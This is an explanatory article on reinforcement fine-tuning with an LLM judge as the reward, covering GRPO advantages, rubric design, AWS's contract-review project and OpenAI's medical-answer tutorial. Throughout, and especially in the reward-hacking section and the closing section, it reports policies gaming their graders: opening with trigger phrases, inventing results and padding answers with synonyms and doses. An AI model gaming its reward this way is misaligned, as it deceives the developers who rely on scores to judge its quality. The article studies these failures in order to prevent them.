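# Reinforcement fine-tuning with an LLM judge as the reward: from baseline measurement to deployment

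## How a judge's scores train a model

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further on a particular task. The developer supplies prompts and a way to score answers. The model answers the prompts, and a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler alternative, trains a model to reproduce example answers written in advance. RFT does not need example answers, so it suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it.

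A short program can score some tasks, for instance by comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key. No such program can check whether a contract review covers the clauses that matter, so developers can use a second language model to score work like this. This second model is called the judge, or a "model grader" in OpenAI's documentation, and the model being trained is called the policy. The weakness of this method is that training raises the judge's score, which is only a proxy for the quality of the answer.

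### One training step

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a small example in which a company wants a model to answer customers' questions about its security practices. If a customer asks whether the company has a dedicated security team, the model must return a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation based on an internal policy document. For each question, the training data also include a reference answer that the developer takes as correct.

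The policy first answers the same question several times, producing answers called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. In this example, a program then checks whether each rollout's verdict matches the reference, and a judge (GPT-4o) compares the explanation with the policy document and the reference explanation. Under its instructions, the judge gives 1.0 to an explanation that agrees fully with the document, 0.75 to one with minor omissions, and so on down to 0 for one that is wrong or invents details. The reward is the average of the two scores. A rollout with the right verdict and an explanation marked 0.75 earns 0.875, and one with the wrong verdict and an explanation marked 0.5 earns 0.25.

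The training algorithm then changes the weights to favour the higher-scoring rollouts, and the next step samples from the updated policy. The algorithm receives only the judge's score, so a high score given for a bad reason affects the weights in the same way as one given for a good reason.

### From scores to advantages

Much published work does the conversion from scores to weight changes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares the rollouts for one prompt with one another. If a prompt has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

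$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The advantage is positive if the rollout scored above its group's mean and negative if it scored below. If a judge that gives only 0 (reject) or 1 (accept) accepts one answer in a group of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, the mean rises to 0.75 and each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54.

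| Answers accepted, of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation. The table uses a divisor of seven; a divisor of eight would change the 2.47 to 2.65. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero when a group's scores are all equal.

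The bottom row shows the reason for two of OpenAI's conditions for using RFT. If a policy always fails or always succeeds at a task, the scores in each group are all zeros or all ones, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In the top row, a lone accepted answer gets a strong push, and the push is just as strong if the judge accepted it by mistake, so the judge's mistakes are likely to cause trouble on hard prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this weighting to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division.

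After computing the advantages, GRPO raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers the probability of every token in rollouts with negative ones. Clipping is one of two restraints that keep these changes small. It takes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled, and removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it leaves a set range. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained both judges and policies with GRPO, and set the range for the judges at 0.8 to 1.3.

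The KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) subtracts an amount that grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* weighted this penalty by 0.04. Liu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve their results.

### Where the reward comes from

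Developers have two sources of reward besides a judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then use its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's output, either by comparing a final answer with a key or by running code against tests.

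Researchers began using judges to replace the human comparisons. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant with no human labels for harm. They noted that human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels. Instead, a language model read two answers to a harmful request and chose the better one according to a written principle, drawn from a list of roughly ten. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, and then trained the assistant using the preference model's scores as the reward.

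A year later *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tried "direct-RLAIF", in which a language model supplies the reward during training, without a preference model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and that score is the reward. The survey also gives a reason to prefer this method, which is that a preference model learns from the untrained policy's answers, and these match the policy's current answers less and less well as training goes on.

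OpenAI made the name "reinforcement fine-tuning" familiar when it previewed a product by that name on 6 December 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models* (2024). OpenAI then recommended the technique for tasks that are easy to grade against a "correct" answer, in fields such as law, health care and finance. It later opened the method to users of its o4-mini model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reported. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its published timeline, it will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027, but models already trained will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies also offer reinforcement fine-tuning.

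### When a judge is worth using

A program is usually a better choice than a judge when it can check the quality that matters, and its lower running cost is only one reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one of the studies, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. But software tests often accept faulty code, and one reward model in the survey had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

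Many tasks need a judge because they have no answer key. For creative writing or medical advice, even a fallible judge would measure quality better than a program that counted keywords. Fireworks AI, which sells RFT as a service, sets a fairly low bar in its guide *Basics*. The developer should have prompts but no ideal answers to copy, and should be able to tell good output from bad "even if only approximately".

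OpenAI also asks that qualified experts, working independently with the same information as the model, converge on the same answers. If they do not, the task may need reframing. The task should also be hard to pass by guessing. These conditions seem especially reasonable for a judge, since a judge cannot be right about a question on which experts disagree. Many tasks have a part that a program can check, such as the verdict in the security example, so the judge only needs to score the rest.

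### How a judge scores

A pointwise judge scores one answer by itself, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two. People often find comparing easier than scoring, and comparison avoids having to fix a scale. But pairwise judging fits GRPO badly. As *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes, the algorithm needs a number for every rollout, and a pairwise judge provides only a winner. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, while pointwise scoring takes eight. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with pointwise judges for this reason.

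Pointwise scores can tie. If a judge gives all eight rollouts a 7 out of 9, the advantages are zero even though some of the answers may be better than others. To reduce ties, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge puts 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Uniform strictness does no harm under GRPO, because if a judge marks every answer to a prompt one point too low, the group's mean also falls by one point and the advantages stay the same.

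Developers often break the judgment into smaller questions with a rubric, a list of written criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the usual way of combining the results. The judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($a_k = 1$) or not met ($a_k = 0$), each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the security question, a rubric might give weight 3 to "states correctly whether the document covers the point", weight 2 to "invents no details" and weight 1 to "names the relevant passage". An answer that meets the first two criteria but not the last scores 5/6, or 0.83. A rubric shows a developer which criterion an answer failed, but the score does not reflect anything important that the criteria leave out. Gupta and Joshi treat a badly specified rubric as a separate source of error, which a more accurate judge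 does not fix.

A reference answer can also help the judge. Language models struggle to judge whether an answer is correct when they cannot answer the question themselves, according to earlier research cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). With a reference, the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is easier. However, someone has to write the references, and a good answer to an open-ended task may look quite different from the reference.

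### Reward hacking

Whatever form the judging takes, the score is a proxy reward: it stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the developer cares about. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation between the two as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

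Noise is variation in the score that is unrelated to the answer's content, such as a judge giving the same answer 0.6 on one reading and 0.7 on the next. Bias is error that depends on features of the answer, such as extra credit for length, flattery or self-praise. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. In terms of the sum, Wang and colleagues define it as average bias rising during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

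The difference between bias and noise matters because training adds up the effects of many rollouts. Suppose a judge gives 0.1 extra to any answer that ends by praising itself, and its scores also scatter at random by about 0.3. In a single group, the scatter hides the bonus. Averaged over 10,000 rollouts, the scatter shrinks to about 0.003 (0.3 divided by the square root of 10,000), but the bonus is still 0.1. GRPO can even magnify a small bias, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks along with the bonus. Suppose eight answers are equally good, two of them praise themselves, and the noise is negligible. Those two have advantages of 1.62 and the others −0.54, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001.

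*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) considers a checker that, with probability $p$, reverses its verdict on every rollout in a group. Reversal turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the expected advantage is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$. At $p = 0.2$, the expected advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Plesner and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems with such reversals. The model's average result late in training was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at reversal rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

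These results have wide margins of error (at 20% noise, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better), and other kinds of noise lower scores more. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. They also drew new noise each time a problem came up, so the policy had no lasting pattern to learn.

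In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced such patterns on purpose. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check the answer, and planted errors in that program. Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word did much more damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, against 85.6% with an error-free checker. Once nearly every rollout earns the reward, rewards within a group barely differ and the advantages vanish. When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Wrongly rejecting a common answer format did much less damage, because the model dropped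 the format and kept learning.

A low error rate before training is therefore weak reassurance. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely because of errors that were very rare at the start, as the policy learned to produce the answers that triggered them. Their triggers were artificial and worked every time, and Gupta and Joshi note that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. But the survey also covers a run with a real judge that was susceptible to stock opening phrases, in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Research on mislabelled training data suggests why consistency matters. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* recounts that neural networks can memorise random labels but learn patterns first.

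### The stages of a project

OpenAI's guide lists five steps: write a grader, upload prompts, start the job, monitor it and deploy the result. Its warnings imply that a developer also has to measure the model before training and check afterwards whether it has learned to exploit the grader. The table sets out the full workflow in seven stages. In it, a held-out set is a set of examples used only for testing, and a checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training.

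| Stage | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Measure the baseline | How well does the untrained model do on a held-out set, and does it succeed often enough, but not too often, for training to help? |
| Validate the judge | Do the judge's scores agree with those of qualified people on the kind of answers the policy gives? |
| Audit for loopholes | Can a bad answer get a high score, and could the policy come across it? |
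| Train | Which judge, which rubric and which settings raise true quality as well as the reward? |
| Watch the run | Is quality by some independent measure still rising along with the judge's score? |
| Count the cost | Does the improvement justify the computation that the policy and the judge use? |
| Release | Does the chosen checkpoint beat the baseline on the held-out set, and what would justify withdrawing it? |

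## Contract review on Amazon Nova: the whole workflow in one project

*Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, a post that Amazon Web Services (AWS) published on 30 April 2026, describes a project that covers most of these stages. AWS trained Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's smaller language models, to comment on risks in contracts. The judge was GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The post promotes a service that AWS sells, but it includes much of the judge's prompt and the training settings, so readers can look for gaps in the reward.

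### The task and the data

AWS worked with an unnamed company in the legal industry that wanted to check proposed contracts against its internal guidelines, its past contracts and the relevant country's laws. For each example, the policy receives the contract and a reference document that sets the standard for the review. It returns a list of comments in JSON. Each comment quotes a passage, assesses it and recommends an action.

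The dataset consisted of complete contracts with annotations and comments from legal experts. AWS calls it "relatively small" but does not give its size. AWS's developer guide, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, recommends at least 100 examples for training and 100 for evaluation.

The reference document contains the rules for the review rather than a reference answer, which would be a correct list of comments. The published part of the judge's prompt includes the contract, the reference document, the policy's instructions and the policy's comments, but not the experts' comments. The judge therefore apparently had to decide on its own which issues were valid.

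### From production criteria to a judge's prompt

AWS advises developers to match the reward to the measures they will use to evaluate the model in production. They should define the production criteria and an acceptable level for each, then assign each criterion to a part of the judge's rubric. Before training, they should check that the judge's scores rise and fall with the production measures, and test the judge on both typical and unusual examples.

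This guards against training for the wrong goal, but only if the production criteria reflect what users need. If the production measure is another language model with the same rubric as the training judge, the two will agree even when both are wrong. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers typically split it into separate assertions, check that each is correct and relevant, and look for critical omissions.

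AWS suggests starting with a pointwise judge and a rubric when a developer has no preference data. The contract project used this type. Its judge gives every comment a score from 1 to 5 on each of three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Grounding in the contract | Does the comment quote the contract and identify a valid, relevant issue in the quoted text? |
| Consistency with the reference | Does the reference document justify the concern? |
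| Actionability | Is the recommended action clear, relevant to the comment and based on both documents? |

AWS published only part of the prompt. The published text gives the full scale for grounding but omits the scales for consistency and actionability, so only the output format shows what the judge assesses on those two dimensions. For grounding, a comment earns 5 if it quotes the contract correctly and identifies a "highly relevant, valid, and notable" issue. It earns 3 if the concern has moderate validity, and 1 if it quotes the reference document instead of the contract. The judge must also justify each score in writing, which helps developers see why an answer scored badly.

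If comment $j$ has scores $g_j$, $r_j$ and $a_j$ on the three dimensions, and the answer contains $n$ comments, the answer's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{g_j + r_j + a_j}{3}$$

### Missed faults cost nothing

Suppose a contract has five faults. An answer that flags one of them perfectly gets 5 on every dimension, so it scores 5.0. An answer that flags all five fairly well might have comment scores of 4.33, 4.33, 4.33, 4.00 and 4.00, which average 4.2. A lawyer would almost certainly prefer the complete answer, but GRPO would train the policy to write the single comment. In a group with four answers of each kind, the single-comment answers have advantages of 0.94 and the complete ones −0.94. The formula doesn't penalize missed faults, and any comment that scores below the answer's average lowers the reward, so the policy gains by keeping only its safest comment.

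The published formula doesn't count missing comments, and the unpublished scales probably don't either, because they apply to each comment separately. The judge must also consider whether the policy followed its instructions, so it might mark down a short answer if those instructions asked for every issue. The full reward code could also contain another term that counts missing comments.

LeMAJ, which researchers at AWS developed with the legal software company Robin AI, offers one remedy. Its judge lists the important points that an answer omitted and calculates recall, the number of correct points divided by the total of correct and missing points. In the example, the single comment has a recall of 0.2 and the complete answer 1. Multiplying each answer's score by its recall would give 1.0 and 4.2, which puts the complete answer first. A judge may overlook the same faults as the model being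 trained, but the contract project had experts' comments that could have served as a checklist.

Rewarding coverage may still not prevent omissions. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned Korean court judgments into lists of legal issues. For each issue, a judge checked whether an answer mentioned it and reached the court's conclusion. Their ten-point score gives two points for covering the issues, three for correct conclusions on them and five for predicting the court's final order. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics made the model's reasoning more correct, but the model covered fewer issues. A developer who cares about omissions should therefore track coverage separately from the total score.

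### Five points or pass/fail

In the same post, AWS recommends pass/fail criteria for rubric-based judges because they are more reliable and vary less than scales of 1 to 10. It does not explain why its own contract judge uses a five-point scale. *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon Nova model customization*, which AWS published earlier, on 13 April, told developers nearly the opposite, to avoid simple pass/fail rewards and give partial credit so that the model can learn from small improvements.

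There is some evidence for each view. Lee and colleagues found that different judge models agreed more closely when they marked each issue yes or no than when they scored the whole answer from 0 to 10. However, this comparison changed both the scale and the amount of text each mark covered, so the gain may have come from splitting the answer into issues. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and language models agreed most closely on a scale of 0 to 5. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues that a pass/fail verdict hides how well an answer met a criterion, and recommends at least three grades, such as "not met", "partially met" and "fully met".

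Coarse marks also produce more of the ties that stall GRPO. Three pass/fail marks allow only four different scores for a comment, while three five-point marks allow 13. A developer can recover some of that detail by asking more questions. Grounding, for instance, could be split into three pass/fail questions: whether the quotation is real, whether the issue is valid, and whether it is important. This seems better than a single broad scale because each question is easier to check against a lawyer's answer.

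### Rule checks around the judge

AWS advises developers to run simple programs before the judge to check each answer's format, length, language and any prohibited content, so that obvious failures never reach the judge. For contract review, a program can confirm that the output is valid JSON with all the required fields. It could also check whether each quotation appears in the contract, which the judge does under the published prompt. A text search would use less compute and probably be more reliable. AWS does not state which of its recommended checks the contract project used in training.

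A check can act as a gate, so a failing answer gets zero without a call to the judge. The developer can instead weight the check's result and add it to the judge's score. A gate saves money and prevents a well-written but unusable answer from earning a reward. But the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails the gate.

*Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (AWS, 2026) describes a similar problem in a different project. AWS wanted Nova Lite 2.0 to ask clarifying questions before writing code. At first, the model earned a bonus for asking, but only if its final code passed the tests. The tasks were so hard that the code almost never passed, and another reward term favored short conversations. The model settled on guessing in its first turn and stopped learning.

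AWS then added a separate reward for asking clarifying questions, given only if the model eventually wrote some code, and a penalty for guessing immediately. The rate of clarifying questions rose from about 34% to 96%, but the code hardly improved. The correctness score had the largest weight in the reward, but it was the same for every rollout because the testing program never ran the model's code. A component that is equal across a group has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. The total reward still looked healthy because the other components varied. AWS now recommends tracking the standard deviation of each component within groups, which would have revealed the fault immediately.

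Policies can also exploit rules. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a hand-written reward for surface features of legal writing. Its accuracy on yes/no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% while the reward climbed. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model trained with a fixed extra reward for citing genuine statutes scored higher on that reward than one trained with a varying schedule, but did worse at the legal task. Rule checks are therefore safest as minimum requirements, such as valid JSON, because rewarding each extra citation creates an incentive to pad answers.

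### When a call to the judge fails

A call to the judge can fail because the service is overloaded or because the judge returns output that a program cannot parse. AWS recommends retrying and, if that fails, returning a "neutral" reward of 0.5 so that one failure does not stop the training step. But GRPO compares rewards within a group, so 0.5 is neutral only if it equals the group's mean.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and seven of eight rollouts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The call for the eighth fails. The table shows the advantages under three ways of handling the failure, using the sample standard deviation as before.

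| Handling of the failed call | Rollouts scored 0.9 | Rollouts scored 0.8 | Rollouts scored 0.7 | Failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the group | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | none |
| Give it 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.29 | −0.48 | −2.02 |
| Give it 0 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0 | −2.39 |

The eighth answer may be as good as the rest, but a reward of 0.5 pushes the policy away from it about four times as hard as from the answers that the judge scored lowest. If the other seven had all scored 0.2, the same 0.5 would have made the eighth answer look like the best in the group. AWS's sample code in the post of 13 April returns 0 after a failed call, which is worse in the original example because the policy is no longer pushed away from the answers that the judge scored lowest.

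Occasional random failures only add noise, but failures that depend on the answer add bias. For example, a long list of comments requires a long output from the judge, which may exceed a length limit. The policy would then learn to write fewer comments in groups that usually score above 0.5, while in groups that usually score below 0.5 it would learn to write answers that make the judge fail. Excluding failed rollouts from the calculation removes this direct incentive.

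The contract project's judge scores from 1 to 5, and AWS does not show how it converted those scores into rewards. If the training algorithm received the scores unchanged, a fallback of 0.5 would be below the judge's minimum score of 1.

### Testing the judge

AWS recommends four tests of a judge:

- Scoring the same answers several times shows how much the scores vary by chance.
- Comparing the scores with those of a second judge model can expose blind spots that the two models do not share.
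- Asking people to review samples of rollouts from time to time can catch systematic errors.
- Running a fixed suite of known good and bad answers after each change to the judge shows whether the change has broken anything.

The developer guide adds that the judge should agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another.

AWS reports no results from these tests for the contract judge, although other research suggests that the tests matter. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores for single answers changed between repeats and clustered near the top of the scale. Answers that people or models had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, but rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Lee and colleagues found that a language-model judge was more lenient than lawyers because it accepted legal concepts that were merely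 similar to the right one. Repeated scoring would not reveal this leniency, and a second judge might be lenient in the same way.

A suite for contract review should therefore include comments that quote a real clause but misread it, as well as complete and incomplete reviews of the same contract. The example with five faults would have revealed the missing penalty for omissions before training.

### Training settings

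AWS ran the training with its Nova Forge SDK, which Amazon has since deprecated in favour of version 3 of its SageMaker Python SDK. The table lists the main published settings. The explanations of batch size, weight refresh and rollout age follow AWS's *您的 Amazon 环境中的自定义奖励函数* ("Custom reward functions in your Amazon environment").

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | Sets the size of the group that GRPO compares |
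| Batch size | 64 rollouts | Covers eight prompts per training step |
| Training steps | 516 | Gives 33,024 rollouts in total |
| Temperature | 1 | Samples words at the policy's own probabilities, so rollouts differ |
| Refit frequency | 4 | Refreshes the copy of the policy that writes rollouts after every four batches |
| Age tolerance | 2 | Limits how many versions out of date a rollout may be |
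| Upper clipping limit | 0.28 | Puts the top of the clipping range at 1.28 times a token's old probability |
| Reasoning | Off | Makes the policy answer without reasoning first |
| Checkpoint interval | 32 steps | Saves copies of the policy for later comparison |

The refit frequency and age tolerance matter because the policy generates new rollouts while it is still being trained on earlier ones. This saves time, but some rollouts come from an older version of the policy. A higher age tolerance wastes fewer rollouts but can make training less stable. AWS recommends an age tolerance of 2, which the project used. It also recommends a clipping limit of 0.3, close to the project's 0.28.

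At eight rollouts per prompt, 33,024 rollouts means prompts were used 4,128 times. Unless the small dataset contained thousands of contracts, each one was used several times in training. The published settings do not list a KL penalty, and the sample settings in AWS's developer guide set it to zero, so the project probably relied on clipping alone.

### The results and the evidence for them

The RFT model scored 4.33 out of 5, the highest of the five models AWS compared. It beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from autumn 2025, and a version of Nova 2 Lite trained with SFT. The RFT and SFT models both scored a perfect 1.00 for valid JSON structure.

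During its SFT runs, AWS saw repetitive comments and Unicode characters that do not belong in normal text, which it attributes to overfitting or an unbalanced dataset. It reports that these problems did not appear in the RFT checkpoints, and credits the reward. However, the published formula does not penalise repetition, since the judge evaluates each comment independently and two copies of a perfect comment still average 5.0. A simpler explanation is that RFT does not train the model to copy a small set of examples, so the model has less opportunity to pick up their quirks.

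The score of 4.33 comes from a language-model judge. Each model wrote several comments per contract, and AWS counted only the highest score. AWS describes the result as an upper bound and argues that the method fairly compares models that write one comment with models that write several. But it can make a model look much better than its typical output, and a lawyer using the model would have to read the lower-scoring comments too. For example, suppose each comment independently has a 20% chance of scoring 5 and otherwise scores 3. The average comment scores 3.4, but the best of five averages 4.34, because at least one scores 5 about 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$).

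This scoring also does not follow AWS's own advice to match the reward to production. Training used the average score across comments and the evaluation used the best comment's score, but a lawyer needs a complete and accurate list of faults. Neither score would measure whether the model had learned to flag fewer faults.

AWS also tested the trained model with a judge prompt it calls "aligned but not identical" to the one used in training. It reports that performance "remained strong", without giving a figure, and concludes that the model learned general qualities instead of one judge's preferences. The test makes it less likely that the model depended on the training prompt's exact wording. But two prompts with closely related criteria can share the same omissions, and AWS does not report testing with a different judge model.

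AWS doesn't report any ratings of the final model by lawyers, the size of the test set, or a margin of error for the score. It calls the model "production-ready" in its results but describes the contract case as a technical demonstration in its disclaimer. The evidence supports only the claim that training raised the best comment's score from a judge using criteria close to those of the reward. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* recommends testing the original and trained models on the same examples and reading samples of their output by hand. For contract review, lawyers could read each model's list of comments without knowing which model wrote it, and count how many of the experts' original comments it contains.

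## Clinical answers at OpenAI: measuring the baseline and rewriting the judge

OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (23 May 2025) describes training o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to answer medical questions. Partway through the project, the model learned to exploit its judge. The tutorial includes the code, the full prompts of two successive judges and the scores from repeated runs, so readers can check much of the arithmetic.

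### The questions

Each question describes a case and asks for one thing, such as a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. The model must reply with "exactly one phrase", and the dataset supplies a reference answer. The cases come from exams, although OpenAI describes them as real-world transcripts. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) built the dataset from multiple-choice medical questions. They removed questions that three small models all answered correctly and those without one clear answer, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rest as open-ended questions.

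OpenAI kept the 9,169 questions that open with a patient's age, then drew 100 at random for training and another 100 for testing. It did not check the reference answers.

### The untrained model's scores

Before training, OpenAI ran o4-mini and o3, a stronger model, three times each on the 100 training questions. A short program scored each answer, giving 85% of the weight to how similar its wording was to the reference answer and 15% to whether the two matched exactly.

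| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| o3 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.593 | 0.599 |

In o4-mini's first run, 84 of the 100 answers scored below 1. OpenAI sorted these into three groups by score:

| Score | Kind of error | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Wording or formatting | gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus |
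| 0.3 to 0.8 | Partial match | hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma |
| Below 0.3 | Little in common | amygdala | hippocampus |

The tutorial labels these averages "accuracy", but they don't measure how often the model was right. The correct answer "Gallstone ileus" loses 0.18 for a missing space, and the wrong answer "amygdala" gets 0.18 for sharing letters with "hippocampus". A clinician might have put o4-mini's true success rate well above or below 0.58.

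### When training can help

OpenAI took the baseline of about 0.6 as a strong sign that training would work. This reasoning follows from the conditions in its developer guide: the model must sometimes succeed, its scores must not all be at the minimum or all at the maximum, experts must agree on the answers, and the model must not be able to score well by guessing. Each condition has a basis in the advantage formula.

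The first two concern the size of the advantages. Suppose a judge accepts a share $p$ of the answers to a question. With the standard deviation computed over the whole group, the average size of an advantage is

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This equals 1 when the judge accepts half the answers, 0.6 when it accepts a tenth, and 0 when it accepts all or none. On hard questions, small groups often contain no successful answers. If each answer has a 10% chance of success, 43% of groups of eight contain none ($0.9^8 = 0.43$) and provide no training signal. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reused mathematics problems that a model solved about half the time. Accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary GRPO, which later caught up.

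This condition applies to each question separately, so an average doesn't show whether it is met. A model with a 60% pass rate might solve every question 60% of the time, which is close to ideal, or it might always solve 60% of the questions and never solve the rest, which makes every advantage zero. OpenAI had three answers to each question and could have counted the questions on which the scores varied, but it published only the averages.

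Agreement among experts affects the sign of the advantages. If a reference answer is wrong, correct answers to that question get negative advantages. OpenAI's final run went through its 100 questions five times, so any wrong reference would have pushed the policy in the same wrong direction on each pass.

Guessing matters because the formula doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses will get about two of eight rollouts right. Each of those gets an advantage of 1.73, which also applies to any faulty reasoning before the answer. Chen and colleagues turned their exam questions into open ones partly for this reason.

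### String matching as the reward

OpenAI first used the string-matching program as the reward. The reward stayed flat during training, and OpenAI concluded that the signal was not rich enough for the model to learn from.

The baseline errors suggest why. When rollouts for a question differ in score, much of the difference comes from spelling and word choice, so the advantages favour answers worded like the reference over answers that are medically closer to it. The similarity measure also ignores extra words, so any answer that contains every word of the reference earns at least 0.85. This reward, too, was therefore open to padding, though OpenAI does not report that the policy exploited it.

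A language model can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues checked 200 scoring decisions on their dataset by hand. GPT-4o, asked only whether an answer agreed with the reference, was right in 94.5% to 96.5% of cases. A program that searched the response for the reference answer was right in 70.5% to 74.5%.

### The first judge and the padded answers

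OpenAI then made GPT-4.1 the judge and gave it a rubric that added up partial credits:

- 0.15 for an exact match
- 0.35 for a clinical synonym
- 0.35 for the same disease family
- 0.15 for a shared term
- −0.10 for a completely unrelated answer

The policy soon learned to exploit the judge by padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. This raised scores, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. When the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, the model might write "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and then add more.

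Scoring some possible answers by hand shows why this worked. The scores in the table are based on the assumption that an exact match also counts as a synonym, a member of the same family and a shared term.

| Answer (reference: aspirin) | Exact | Synonym | Family | Shared term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| acetylsalicylic acid | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.70 |
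| chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| nitroglycerin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The padded answer scores higher than "acetylsalicylic acid", another correct name for aspirin. It would also score higher than plain "aspirin" if the judge applied the rubric more strictly and did not count an identical word as a synonym, because "aspirin" would then get only 0.65.

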